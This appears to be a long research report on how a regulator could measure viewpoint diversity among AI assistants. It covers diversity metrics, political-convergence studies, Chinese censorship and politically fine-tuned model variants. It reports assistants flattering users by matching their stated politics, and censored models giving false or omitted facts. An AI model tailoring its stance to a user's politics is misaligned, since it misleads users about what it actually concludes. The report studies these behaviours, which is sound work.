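Entropy is zero when every answer gives the same viewpoint, and it rises as the answers spread out. The effective number, exp(*H*), converts entropy into the number of equally common viewpoints that would give the same diversity. Three equally common viewpoints have an entropy of 1.10 and an effective number of 3. If 80% of the answers give one viewpoint and two other viewpoints get 10% each, the effective number is 1.9. Wright and colleagues prefer the effective number because it allows direct comparisons. Doubling the number of equally common viewpoints doubles the effective number but adds only 0.69 to the entropy.

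The result depends on how the coder defines viewpoints. If the coder splits each viewpoint into two equally common versions, the effective number doubles, although the assistant has not changed. Counting refusals as a viewpoint can also raise the number. An assistant that refuses 60 times in 100, and otherwise divides evenly for and against a rent cap, has an effective number of 2 without the refusals and 2.6 with them. Declining to answer would raise its diversity score, so the refusal rate belongs in a separate column.

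Entropy also ignores disparity. Rao's quadratic entropy includes it:

*Q* = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ

The sum runs over all pairs of viewpoints, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between viewpoints *i* and *j*. *Q* is therefore the average distance between two answers drawn at random. Suppose an assistant supports a full rent cap, supports the limited version and opposes any cap, each a third of the time. If every pair of viewpoints is a distance of 1 apart, *Q* is 0.67, which is 1 minus the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1. If the limited version is 0.4 from a full cap and 0.6 from no cap, *Q* falls to 0.44. Rao's index is less sensitive than the effective number to a coder who divides viewpoints too finely, but it requires someone to set the distances.

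Many studies take the distances from embeddings and report the mean pairwise similarity of *n* answers:

mean similarity = [2 / *n*(*n* − 1)] × Σ cos(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), with each pair counted once

Here *x*ᵢ is the embedding of answer *i*. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. If the distance is 1 minus the cosine, the mean similarity is Rao's index in another form, equal to 1 − *Qn*/(*n* − 1). Schaeffer and colleagues convert an average *Q* of 0.191, from 50 answers per model, into a similarity of 0.805. They warn that such a figure could come from one dominant idea with a few exceptions, or from mild rephrasings of a single idea.

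Other measures compare a model's answers with a survey of the public. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is *H*(*M*) − ½[*H*(*P*) + *H*(*R*)], where *H* is Shannon entropy, *P* is the public's distribution of answers, *R* is the model's, and *M* is the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. "Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" (2023), by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

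The choice between Wasserstein distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence can change which assistant appears closer to the public. Suppose half the public strongly agrees with rent caps and half strongly disagrees, on a five-point scale. One assistant always answers "neither" and another always strongly agrees. Both have a Wasserstein distance of 2 points from the public. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1 for the neutral assistant and only 0.31 for the partisan one, because this measure ignores the order of the options and nobody in the survey chose "neither". Both measures also treat each question separately. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) criticises this practice, since a model could match the public on every question and still combine opinions in ways that few people do.

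### Within-model, between-model and pooled diversity

Ecologists face a version of the pluralism regulator's problem. Schaeffer and colleagues describe two forests with the same 50 species. In one, every plot contains all 50, while in the other, each plot contains only one species, which differs from plot to plot. Counting the species in the whole forest gives 50 in both cases.

For assistants, within-model diversity is how varied each model's answers are, between-model diversity is how much the models differ, and pooled diversity is how varied all their answers are together. Each can be expressed as an effective number. The within-model number is exp(Σ *w*ₘ*H*ₘ), where *H*ₘ is the entropy of model *m*'s answers and *w*ₘ is its weight. The pooled number is the exponential of the entropy of all the answers combined, using the same weights. Dividing the pooled number by the within-model number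 gives the between-model number, which is the effective number of distinct assistants.

| Three assistants and three viewpoints | Within | Between | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gives all three viewpoints equally often | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Each gives one viewpoint, different from the others' | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Each favours a different viewpoint (80%) and gives the other two 10% each | 1.89 | 1.58 | 3 |
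| Each gives a different single viewpoint, and they have 90%, 5% and 5% of use | 1 | 1.48 | 1.48 |

The first row shows internal pluralism and the second shows external pluralism, but the pooled number is 3 in both. A regulator that published only that number could not tell a market of balanced assistants from a market of partisan ones, where a person who uses only one assistant sees only one viewpoint.

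The last row weights the assistants by use. The entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 2 × 0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.394, and exp(0.394) is about 1.48. All three viewpoints are still available, but nine in ten answers give the same one. Equal weights measure the choice available to the public, while weights by use come closer to measuring exposure diversity, so a regulator should publish both results. If the assistants in the first row also had 90%, 5% and 5% of use, their pooled number would stay at 3. The more one assistant dominates, the more the range of views the public sees depends on that assistant's internal pluralism.

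The right weights would be each assistant's share of political questions. Until the companies disclose those shares, a regulator could calculate a range of results from different estimates. The estimates matter, because shares of 60%, 20% and 20% would give the three single-view assistants a pooled number of 2.59 instead of 1.48.

An assistant that gives each user one of three viewpoints at random gets the same within-model number, 3, as one that explains all three in every answer, but only the second shows an individual user more than one viewpoint. Coders should therefore also count the viewpoints in each answer, which gives an average of 1 for the first assistant and 3 for the second.

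Papers define the between-model term differently, so a reported figure can't be interpreted without its formula. Yao subtracts the average within-group number from the pooled number instead of dividing the pooled number by it. For three equally used assistants that each express a single, different view, subtraction gives 2 and division gives 3. With Rao's index, within-model and between-model diversity add up to the pooled figure, and the between-model part for the same assistants is 0.67. Schaeffer and colleagues also plot a version that compares only the directions of the models' average embeddings. Its parts don't add up to the pooled figure, since 0.191 within models and 0.184 between them sum to 0.375, while the pooled figure is 0.341.

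### Choosing a baseline

A similarity score shows convergence only when compared with a suitable baseline. "Artificial Hivemind" compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.11 for unrelated prompts, which almost any two texts on the same subject would exceed. For answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, they found a median of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in "Artificial Hivemind" exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains under the stricter comparison.

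Human answers would be the best baseline for judging whether assistants narrow public debate, but they are increasingly hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants and discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Majer and colleagues avoided this problem by using book reviews from 2017 or earlier. For political questions, face-to-face interviews would be less likely than online forms to collect model-written answers.

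Peter and colleagues used base models to see what post-training removes. Base models produce more irrelevant text, which would inflate their measured diversity, so the researchers compared only the climate solutions that each answer mentioned. Surveys don't work for this comparison because base models' answers vary too much with the phrasing of the questions, according to earlier work reviewed in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026). Outsiders also usually cannot obtain the base models behind commercial assistants. Wright and colleagues used up to 40 Google results per topic as their baseline, which suits the different question of what people lose when they ask an assistant instead of reading search results.

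Any comparison between assistants also needs an estimate of how much their answers would differ by chance. Yao split one set of answers into two random halves and found that about 30% of the groups of opinions in one half had no match in the other. A regulator that compared ChatGPT with Gemini and found the same percentage of unmatched groups would have no evidence that the two assistants differed.

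### Wording, topics, facts and stance

Answers to the London voter's question about rents can vary in at least four ways.

| What varies | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "A cap would protect tenants." | "Tenants would be safer with a cap." |
| Topic | Discusses tenants' security | Discusses housebuilding |
| Facts | Reports what happened to rents in one city | Reports what happened in another |
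| Stance | Supports a cap | Opposes a cap |

Embeddings respond to all four, so a rise in measured diversity may be only a change in phrasing. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found this in solutions to mathematics problems. It split the average distance between solutions into a part from pairs that used the same approach and a part from pairs that used different ones. Training meant to increase diversity made the texts vary more, but mainly because the model wrote out the same approach in more ways.

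Wright and colleagues measure epistemic diversity, which they define as the diversity of claims about the world. They divided 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, then grouped the claims that imply each other. An assistant can score well by reporting many uncontroversial details about rents, even if it never mentions an argument against its own conclusion. Yao's method discards facts and keeps opinions, so the two methods could rank the same assistants in opposite orders.

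Topic salience, meaning how often answers raise a subject, can shift without any change of stance. Peter and colleagues sorted the climate solutions into 48 topics. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher in large post-trained models than in base models, while changes to the economic system appeared less often. A test of stance would classify all of these answers as supporting action on climate change and miss the change in which solutions they mention. Which options an assistant lists may matter as much to a voter as its verdict on any one of them.

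A model's answers can also include a wide range of points but only a narrow range of overall positions. Majer and colleagues describe each book review by the mix of points it makes, then group reviews with similar mixes into "latent perspectives". When Gemini 2.5 wrote as a series of characters, its reviews covered 98% of the points that human reviewers made about a book. But when the researchers sorted reviews into five perspectives, Gemini's reviews covered only 1.6 of them on average, while human reviews covered 4.9. An assistant might likewise mention every argument about rents and still nearly always weigh them the same way.

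### What a regulator's test would specify

Stance and topic matter most for pluralism, so a regulator should report them separately, use facts as supporting evidence and leave wording out. Before collecting any answers, it would have to publish the following:

- **Issues and prompts:** who chooses them, in which languages, and how many wordings each issue gets. The regulator should keep some prompts secret so that developers cannot train for them.
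- **Products:** the version, the date, the account settings and whether web search is on. Timoneda found that two releases of Grok treated liberal and conservative users differently, so the test would have to follow major updates.
- **Samples:** how many answers to each prompt, and the coverage they must reach.
- **Coding:** the list of viewpoints, how to add new ones, the treatment of refusals and the share of answers that people check.
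- **Calculation:** the formulas for within-model, between-model and pooled diversity, with equal weights and with weights by use.
- **Comparison:** the baseline, and the difference that chance alone would produce.

Measuring viewpoint diversity would also require a rule for questions with an established answer. If every assistant says that human activity is warming the climate, the effective number of stances is 1, but the public has lost nothing that media pluralism protects. Timoneda's study set a single target for climate change and for the condemnation of Nazism, and a neutral range for abortion and Catalan independence. IssueBench accepts that people may want one consistent stance on its 25 issues about crime or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. Peter and colleagues warn against pursuing diversity for its own sake, since post-training also removes toxic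 and inaccurate text. Errors can raise a diversity score, because a count of distinct claims includes invented ones.

The regulator should test established claims for accuracy and leave them out of the diversity index. The list of established claims should be short, give the evidence for each entry and come from a body independent of ministers, because whoever draws it up could use it to keep an inconvenient dispute out of the index. It should contain only factual claims, not policy conclusions drawn from them. If research had established that rent caps reduce the number of flats to let, an assistant that said so would not be narrowing the debate. But some voters would accept fewer flats in return for secure tenancies, so if every assistant concluded from this research that caps were a mistake, the index should count that agreement as lost pluralism.

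## How much the leading assistants differ in viewpoint

If every assistant concluded that rent caps were a mistake, the London voter would not benefit from the assistants having different owners. Researchers have compared models from different developers on political questions and on creative tasks, such as writing a metaphor. The political results matter more for pluralism, but the debate about whether all models give the same answers began with the creative tasks.

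### Creative and one-word answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests from real conversations to more than 70 models and reported on 25 of those models in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times. The average similarity between the answers of two different models ranged from 71% to 82%. These figures compare embeddings, which are numerical representations of the texts, so they don't mean that the answers shared 71% of their words or ideas. Some answers did share exact phrases. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

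Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline and showed that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request, but some real convergence remains. They also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Less common ideas included a sculptor (18.4%) and a pickpocket (16.4%). These figures add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study had human answers to the same request, so it is unclear whether people would have been more original.

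The original data also show that the models were not interchangeable. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight of the 25 models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that those answers would have come from about 22 models if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, and from one if the models had nothing in common.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 models that anyone can download with answers that volunteers wrote to the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from two different people. The models were more alike than the people in every language except Basque, in which some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the volunteers', and the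 researchers checked the effect of length only on how much each model repeated itself. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, so asking a second model brings more variety than asking the same one again.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for single words and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. Between July and October 2026, 105 models answered 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Models that avoided the most common answer often agreed on the second choice. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. Models from leading American and Chinese labs were about equally predictable from the other models' answers.

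For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students surveyed around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. For example, only 31% of the students named an oak first. With one vote per model, the effective number of answers per category was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. The clearest exception was countries, where two-thirds of the students named the United States while the models spread their answers across Japan, France, Canada and others. A group of similar people can therefore vary less than the models when their background suggests the answer.

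These studies make it reasonable to expect convergence elsewhere, but they don't measure political agreement. Two assistants may both choose "oak" and still disagree about rent caps, or describe a rent cap in different words and still reach the same conclusion.

### Stances on political issues

The strongest evidence of political convergence comes from IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues' collection of writing requests. In November 2024 they tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Every model had a clear tendency on at least 70% of the 212 issues, meaning that at least half of its answers on an issue took the same stance, which could be neutral. GPT-4o-mini usually stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion but wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans.

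The models' tendencies were nearly identical. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two least similar models, averaged across the issues, was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal weights, that gives a between-model number of 2^0.02, or about 1.01, where 1 means the two models behave as one and 2 means they never give the same stance. Twenty of the issues matched questions from an American website where volunteers vote on policies. On 17 of those twenty, the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. On ten issues they were more extreme than either party's voters. Democrats were about evenly split on the death penalty, for example, while every model leaned clearly against it.

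American readers notice the same tendency. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which 10,007 people compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, and they saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The answers were anonymous, so the companies' reputations cannot explain the ratings. The perceived slant varied by topic. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

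A newer study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), found more variety. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues gave six models 107 policy proposals, mostly from Swedish voting guides, and asked for speeches, letters, opinion pieces and other texts about each. The table shows the number of proposals on which at least half of a model's answers were neutral, or gave only arguments in favour, when the prompt didn't specify a side. The correlation column shows how closely a model's positions followed those of the other five on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

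| Model | Mostly neutral | Mostly one-sided support | Correlation with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 0.79 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 0.63 |

GPT differed from the others mainly by being more balanced, while Grok differed in its politics. On a scale from −2 (opposed) to +2 (in favour), Grok scored +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03. It scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, compared with +0.83 for the others. Grok was also more supportive of banning burqas in public, imprisoning children and deporting immigrants for minor offences. It was more conservative on all five proposals, which meant more support for four of them and less for a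 third legal gender, so a general habit of agreeing with the prompt cannot explain the pattern.

The scores are more reliable for comparing models than for judging what any one of them supports. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". That wording invites agreement, and no model's answers were mostly opposed to any proposal. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the answers, and the researchers had not finished checking its labels against human judgements. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant.

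American tests also tend to place Grok to the right of its rivals, but they differ on how far. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used questions from a large voter survey and found every model on the Democratic side, with Grok the most conservative on average. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-played scenarios, on a scale from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Claude scored 25, Gemini 28, GPT 29 and DeepSeek 37. Grok scored −8, but its answers varied so much that this was not significantly different from zero. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reviews other evaluations, which also conflict. Some place Grok in the left-leaning majority, while one found it the only right-leaning model of eight. Grok is probably the most conservative of the leading assistants, but on many issues it may still be left of the American centre.

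### American, Chinese and European models

The models differ more on world politics than on most domestic issues. In IssueBench, they disagreed by far the most on two issues, both about China. Alibaba's largest Qwen model usually wrote positively about China's political system and neutrally about its internet restrictions, while other developers' models were more critical of both.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from the United States, Europe, China, Russia, Israel and the Gulf. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, then showed it its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders, and American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong's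 opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Western models in general were more positive about people associated with equality and minority rights, and Arab models were less so. The American models also differed from one another. Google's Gemini, for example, was especially progressive.

The language of the question had a similar effect to the model's country of origin. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 24 sensitive issues and found that the models often took opposite sides. But in disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to favour the side whose language the question was asked in. A Londoner and a Beijing resident who ask the same assistant about a territorial dispute in their own languages may therefore get more divergent answers than two Londoners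 who use different assistants.

A European-owned assistant does not necessarily have a distinct viewpoint. On the Swedish proposals, the model from France's Mistral was about as close to its American and Chinese rivals as they were to each other. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, did stand out in Buyl and colleagues' study when it answered in French or Spanish, but it is a small model that few people are likely to use as an everyday assistant. Governments may have other good reasons to want a European developer, such as protection against a foreign government cutting off access.

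### Refusals and required omissions

Assistants can also differ in whether they answer. Refusals were rare in the Swedish study: DeepSeek refused 2.9% of the requests, and the others refused less than 1% each. DeepSeek also returned blank text for 7% of the requests, nearly always after reaching a length limit, so those blanks are probably technical failures rather than political refusals.

Refusals are much more common when a user presses for the assistant's own opinion. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations in which users first revealed their politics in small talk and later pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT took a position and matched it to the user's politics, while Google's downloadable model Gemma refused everyone. Claude answered 35% of the time when the user was strongly conservative, and almost never otherwise. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals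 centrist answers. All the systems agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, so they are able to take sides, and their restraint on abortion is a policy.

Someone who asked all of these assistants the abortion question would get very different replies, but the differences would mainly reflect the developers' rules for handling controversy and would not amount to external pluralism. GPT would repeat the user's own view, and Gemma would offer none. Some of the replies that Timoneda counts as refusals may still have set out both sides.

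In China, rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. ChatGLM, released before the rules took effect, refused 10%.

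Some answers the Chinese models did give were false or left out important facts. One described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Another explained internet regulation without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models.

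Censorship is the most likely explanation, although Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove it. Chinese training text probably contributes, because the models refused more often in Chinese than in English. But the gap between Chinese and American models was larger than the gap between languages. The Chinese models also refused far less on topics the government allows people to discuss, which suggests that weaker technology is not the main cause.

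DeepSeek's omissions appear to have more than one cause. When *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 model on 646 sensitive topics, the service sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which a filter outside the model could produce. But according to research reviewed in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to models trained on its answers, which suggests that training is also a cause. Running the model on a European server may therefore remove only some of the restrictions.

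A regulator should record these omissions separately from viewpoint. An assistant that explains Beijing's position on Taiwan may widen the range of viewpoints available to a British user, but one that calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist only misinforms them. On the Swedish proposals, where Chinese censors had little at stake, DeepSeek's positions were close to those of Claude and Gemini.

### Why models from different developers converge

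Developers train their base models on overlapping collections of web text, and there is experimental evidence that such text can shift a model's politics. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found wording from articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a widely available training collection, about 41 times the number of documents that came from Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained an older Meta model further on 6,400 scripted articles. Almost 80% of the time, its answers in Chinese were then more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect.

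The same study found that commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from state media, so they had probably seen them in training. Across 37 countries, the more tightly the state controlled the media, the more favourably ChatGPT and Claude described the government in its national language. OpenAI and Anthropic have different owners and neither answers to those governments, so shared training text is a plausible reason their models lean the same way. Training text could also contribute to the left-leaning tendency on American issues. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* summarises research by Ceron and colleagues that found more left-leaning than right-leaning material in English training data.

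Similar post-training is the second possible explanation. Parikh tested versions of an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, saved at successive stages of training. The base model gave the other models' favourite one-word answer 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and changed little in later stages. Part of the increase came from learning to answer questions at all. The base model already ranked the favourite first in 68% of categories when Parikh compared the probabilities it assigned to the common answers. The preference therefore seems to come from web text, and post-training makes the model give the preferred answer more consistently.

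The evidence for post-training is less direct on political questions. *We're Cooked!* (2026) summarises work by Bladon and Bent (2026), which found that much of the models' geopolitical bias arises in post-training. Röttger and colleagues point to earlier research in which training models to be truthful tended to make them more left-leaning. They suggest that a model might support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to be fair and kind rather than because Democrats support it. If so, companies that never discussed politics could produce models with the same stance by pursuing similar general aims.

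A third possible cause is that models are trained on each other's output, either because developers use it deliberately or because it is now all over the web. Jiang and colleagues suggest this cause but could not test it because companies keep their training data secret. Parikh found a small clue in OLMo's public data. The word "serendipity" was rare in the examples used for fine-tuning but was the most frequent output of an invented random-word tool in the synthetic part of the data. The transfer of R1's censorship shows that a model trained on another model's answers can pick up its political restrictions. No study has shown how much of the similarity between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini comes from this kind of training.

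None of these causes makes convergence inevitable. Wright and colleagues found that most model families released between late 2022 and 2025 became more varied in the facts they reported, though a Google search still provided at least 18.7% more diversity than GPT-5, the most varied model. Giving models web pages to work from also increased the variety. These results measure variety within each model's answers, not differences between models. But the assistants favour different news outlets, so retrieval could plausibly make their answers differ more from one another.

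### How much external pluralism separate developers supply

On most domestic issues, having separate developers now adds little external pluralism. A voter who switches between Claude, Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek will probably get similar conclusions, stated with somewhat different firmness. GPT is likely to give a more balanced answer, which adds internal pluralism. Grok differs most clearly in stance, mainly on migration, crime and gender. Even if Grok always gave one view on those subjects and the other five always gave the opposite one, the six would count as only 1.57 distinct assistants when weighted equally, and fewer if Grok had less than a sixth of the use.

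That variety also depends on one company. *AI's Political Architecture* describes two possible futures, one in which models compete to offer different, informed political views and another in which billionaires control the media. Grok could fit either. It expresses conservative positions that its rivals mostly don't, but its owner can change what it expresses without telling anyone. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated liberal users on abortion and that Grok 4.3 no longer did.

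The assistants mostly agree on settled questions, such as whether human activity is warming the climate. Their answers vary more by developer on international disputes and on questions about the developers' own governments. Some of this variation is real diversity of viewpoint, particularly between American and Chinese models, but the Chinese models' omissions reduce its value.

These conclusions rest partly on old models. The near-identical stances in IssueBench come from November 2024, Buyl and colleagues' international comparison used models from 2024 or earlier, and the American readers judged answers from early 2025 or before. Bruinsma and colleagues collected answers in July and August 2026, but from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By October, Parikh could test Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8. Rankings can also go out of date quickly. American readers rated OpenAI's models the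 most slanted in 2025, and a year later its model was the most balanced of the six in the Swedish study, though the two studies used different questions and methods, so the change may be smaller than it looks. If other developers also train their models to be more balanced, each assistant will present more views, but users will have less reason to consult a second one.

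## Whether fine-tuned variants of one model differ

Many companies that offer an assistant adapt another company's model instead of developing their own, as the owners of apps B and C do in the earlier example of a market with five apps. If adaptation changes an assistant's conclusions about rents, three apps on one model can give the public three outlooks, and counting models overstates how concentrated public debate is. Counting apps overstates how varied the debate is if adaptation changes only the assistant's name and tone.

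### Four ways to make a variant

A company can retrain a model or change what the model receives with each question. The simplest retraining is fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to chosen texts, such as conservative essays or the company's own advice to customers. Many companies use a cheap method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA update of rank 16 trains 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000, which is less than 1% as many.

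Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

loss = −ln σ(β[ln(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − ln(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))])

Here π is the variant's probability for an answer, π₀ is the original model's, *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the variant favours the preferred answer more strongly than the original model. The original remains the reference throughout, and a larger β keeps the variant closer to it.

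The other two methods don't touch the weights at all.

| Method | What the company changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chosen texts | The weights, towards answers like those texts | Most of the knowledge from the first training |
| Preference training | The weights, towards one kind of answer and away from another | The same, with the original model as the reference point |
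| System prompt | The standing instructions | All the weights, and the model's habits on anything the instructions don't cover |
| Restricted retrieval | The documents the model can search | All the weights, including the habits that determine how the model weighs evidence |

### RightWingGPT and PoliTune

David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, made the first well-known political variant in early 2023. According to his description, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), he fine-tuned a GPT-3 Davinci model, a close relative of ChatGPT, to express views that included support for the traditional family and low taxes and opposition to legalising drugs. A post on the forum Scanalyst quotes his figure of 5,282 training examples. The computing cost only $300, according to the Manhattan Institute's *The Perils of Political and Demographic Biases Embedded in AI Systems*.

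Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, fine-tuned three variants of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rozado trained RightWingGPT on 31,848 snippets, including articles from *National Review* and excerpts from Roger Scruton's books, and LeftWingGPT on 34,434 snippets, including articles from *The Atlantic* and excerpts from Joseph Stiglitz's writing. DepolarizingGPT was trained on the work of a think tank that tries to integrate left and right. On 11 political orientation tests, the first two moved in the intended directions and the third was on average closer to the centre. Rozado plots these shifts on the tests' own charts, which have different scales, so the results can't be summarised as one effect size.

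All 11 tests were multiple-choice, and Rozado called for future work on open answers. RightWingGPT might choose "disagree" on rent caps but still write much the same essay about them as GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote some of the training answers for all three variants, so RightWingGPT learned partly from GPT-3.5's portrayal of a conservative.

*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) added some open questions. The researchers used two small downloadable models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and took conservative posts from Truth Social and left-leaning ones from Reddit. Training on the raw posts had little effect. Training worked better when a larger Llama model turned the posts into about 9,000 conservative and 11,000 left-leaning instructions with answers. The researchers also made sets of 2,800 and 2,300 preference pairs, and using DPO on these produced more coherent answers.

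The PoliTune variants moved in the intended directions on the Political Compass Test. GPT-4 also scored their open answers to five prompts from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right), and the right-tuned models approached 20. But the prompts asked for opinions on subjects such as Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and the model's own ideology, where partisan posts make the expected answer clear. These results don't show whether a right-tuned model would choose different evidence about housing.

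### Training on one subject and testing on others

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning or left-leaning answers, written in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians. Claude wrote the answers to reduce the risk that GPT-4.1 would pick up hidden traits from its own output. The researchers then asked open questions on ten subjects not covered in the training, such as criminal justice and the environment, and GPT-4.1 scored the political lean of each answer from 0 to 1.

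The average answer moved 0.186 to the right after right-leaning training and 0.168 to the left after left-leaning training, leaving the two variants about 0.35 apart on subjects that neither was trained on. The pattern held when models from three other sources judged the answers, and also in a forced-choice test that needed no judge. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

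The effect was smaller in a downloadable model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, where the shifts were 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. It also weakened when the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data. The left-leaning variant kept about half its shift and still differed from the original on all ten subjects, while the right-leaning one differed clearly on only two. Commercial training sets often contain mixed material, so the result without ordinary data is probably nearer the upper end of what companies would see.

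A company could also create a political variant by accident. Training on 62 practical questions about business and finance moved GPT-4.1 by about 0.13 in either direction, depending on the slant of the answers. Training on 50 answers about workplace policy moved it 0.152 to the left. An estate agency that fine-tuned an assistant on its own advice might shift what the assistant tells the London voter about rent caps without intending to.

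Some of these changes don't resemble a coherent outlook. The right-leaning variant's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts meant to elicit hard-right views, but it also rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts meant to elicit hard-left views, which looks partly like weaker restraint. Right-trained variants also preferred turning right or clockwise slightly more often than the original did, which suggests that word association explains some of the shift. Fine-tuning changed a related variant's opinions and also made it less accurate on a factual question. The variant attributed most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people to genes, a claim the researchers class as pseudoscience.

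Training on the language of a particular country or political community can also change open answers, as Waight and colleagues' experiment with scripted Chinese news showed. *ParliaBench* (2025) tested models fine-tuned on speeches from the British Parliament. Its measure of party alignment, which runs from 0 to 1, could distinguish the parties in the generated speeches, and one model, Yi, scored 0.61 to 0.63 for every party. This measure responds to party-specific language, so a convincing imitation of a Labour speech on rents may contain no argument the original model would have left out.

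The table shows how far the tests of the three political experiments reached.

| Variants | Multiple-choice stance | Open answers | Untrained subjects | Choice of facts | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado's three models | Changed | No test | No separate test | No test | No test |
| PoliTune | Changed | Changed on five prompts | No separate test | No test | No test |
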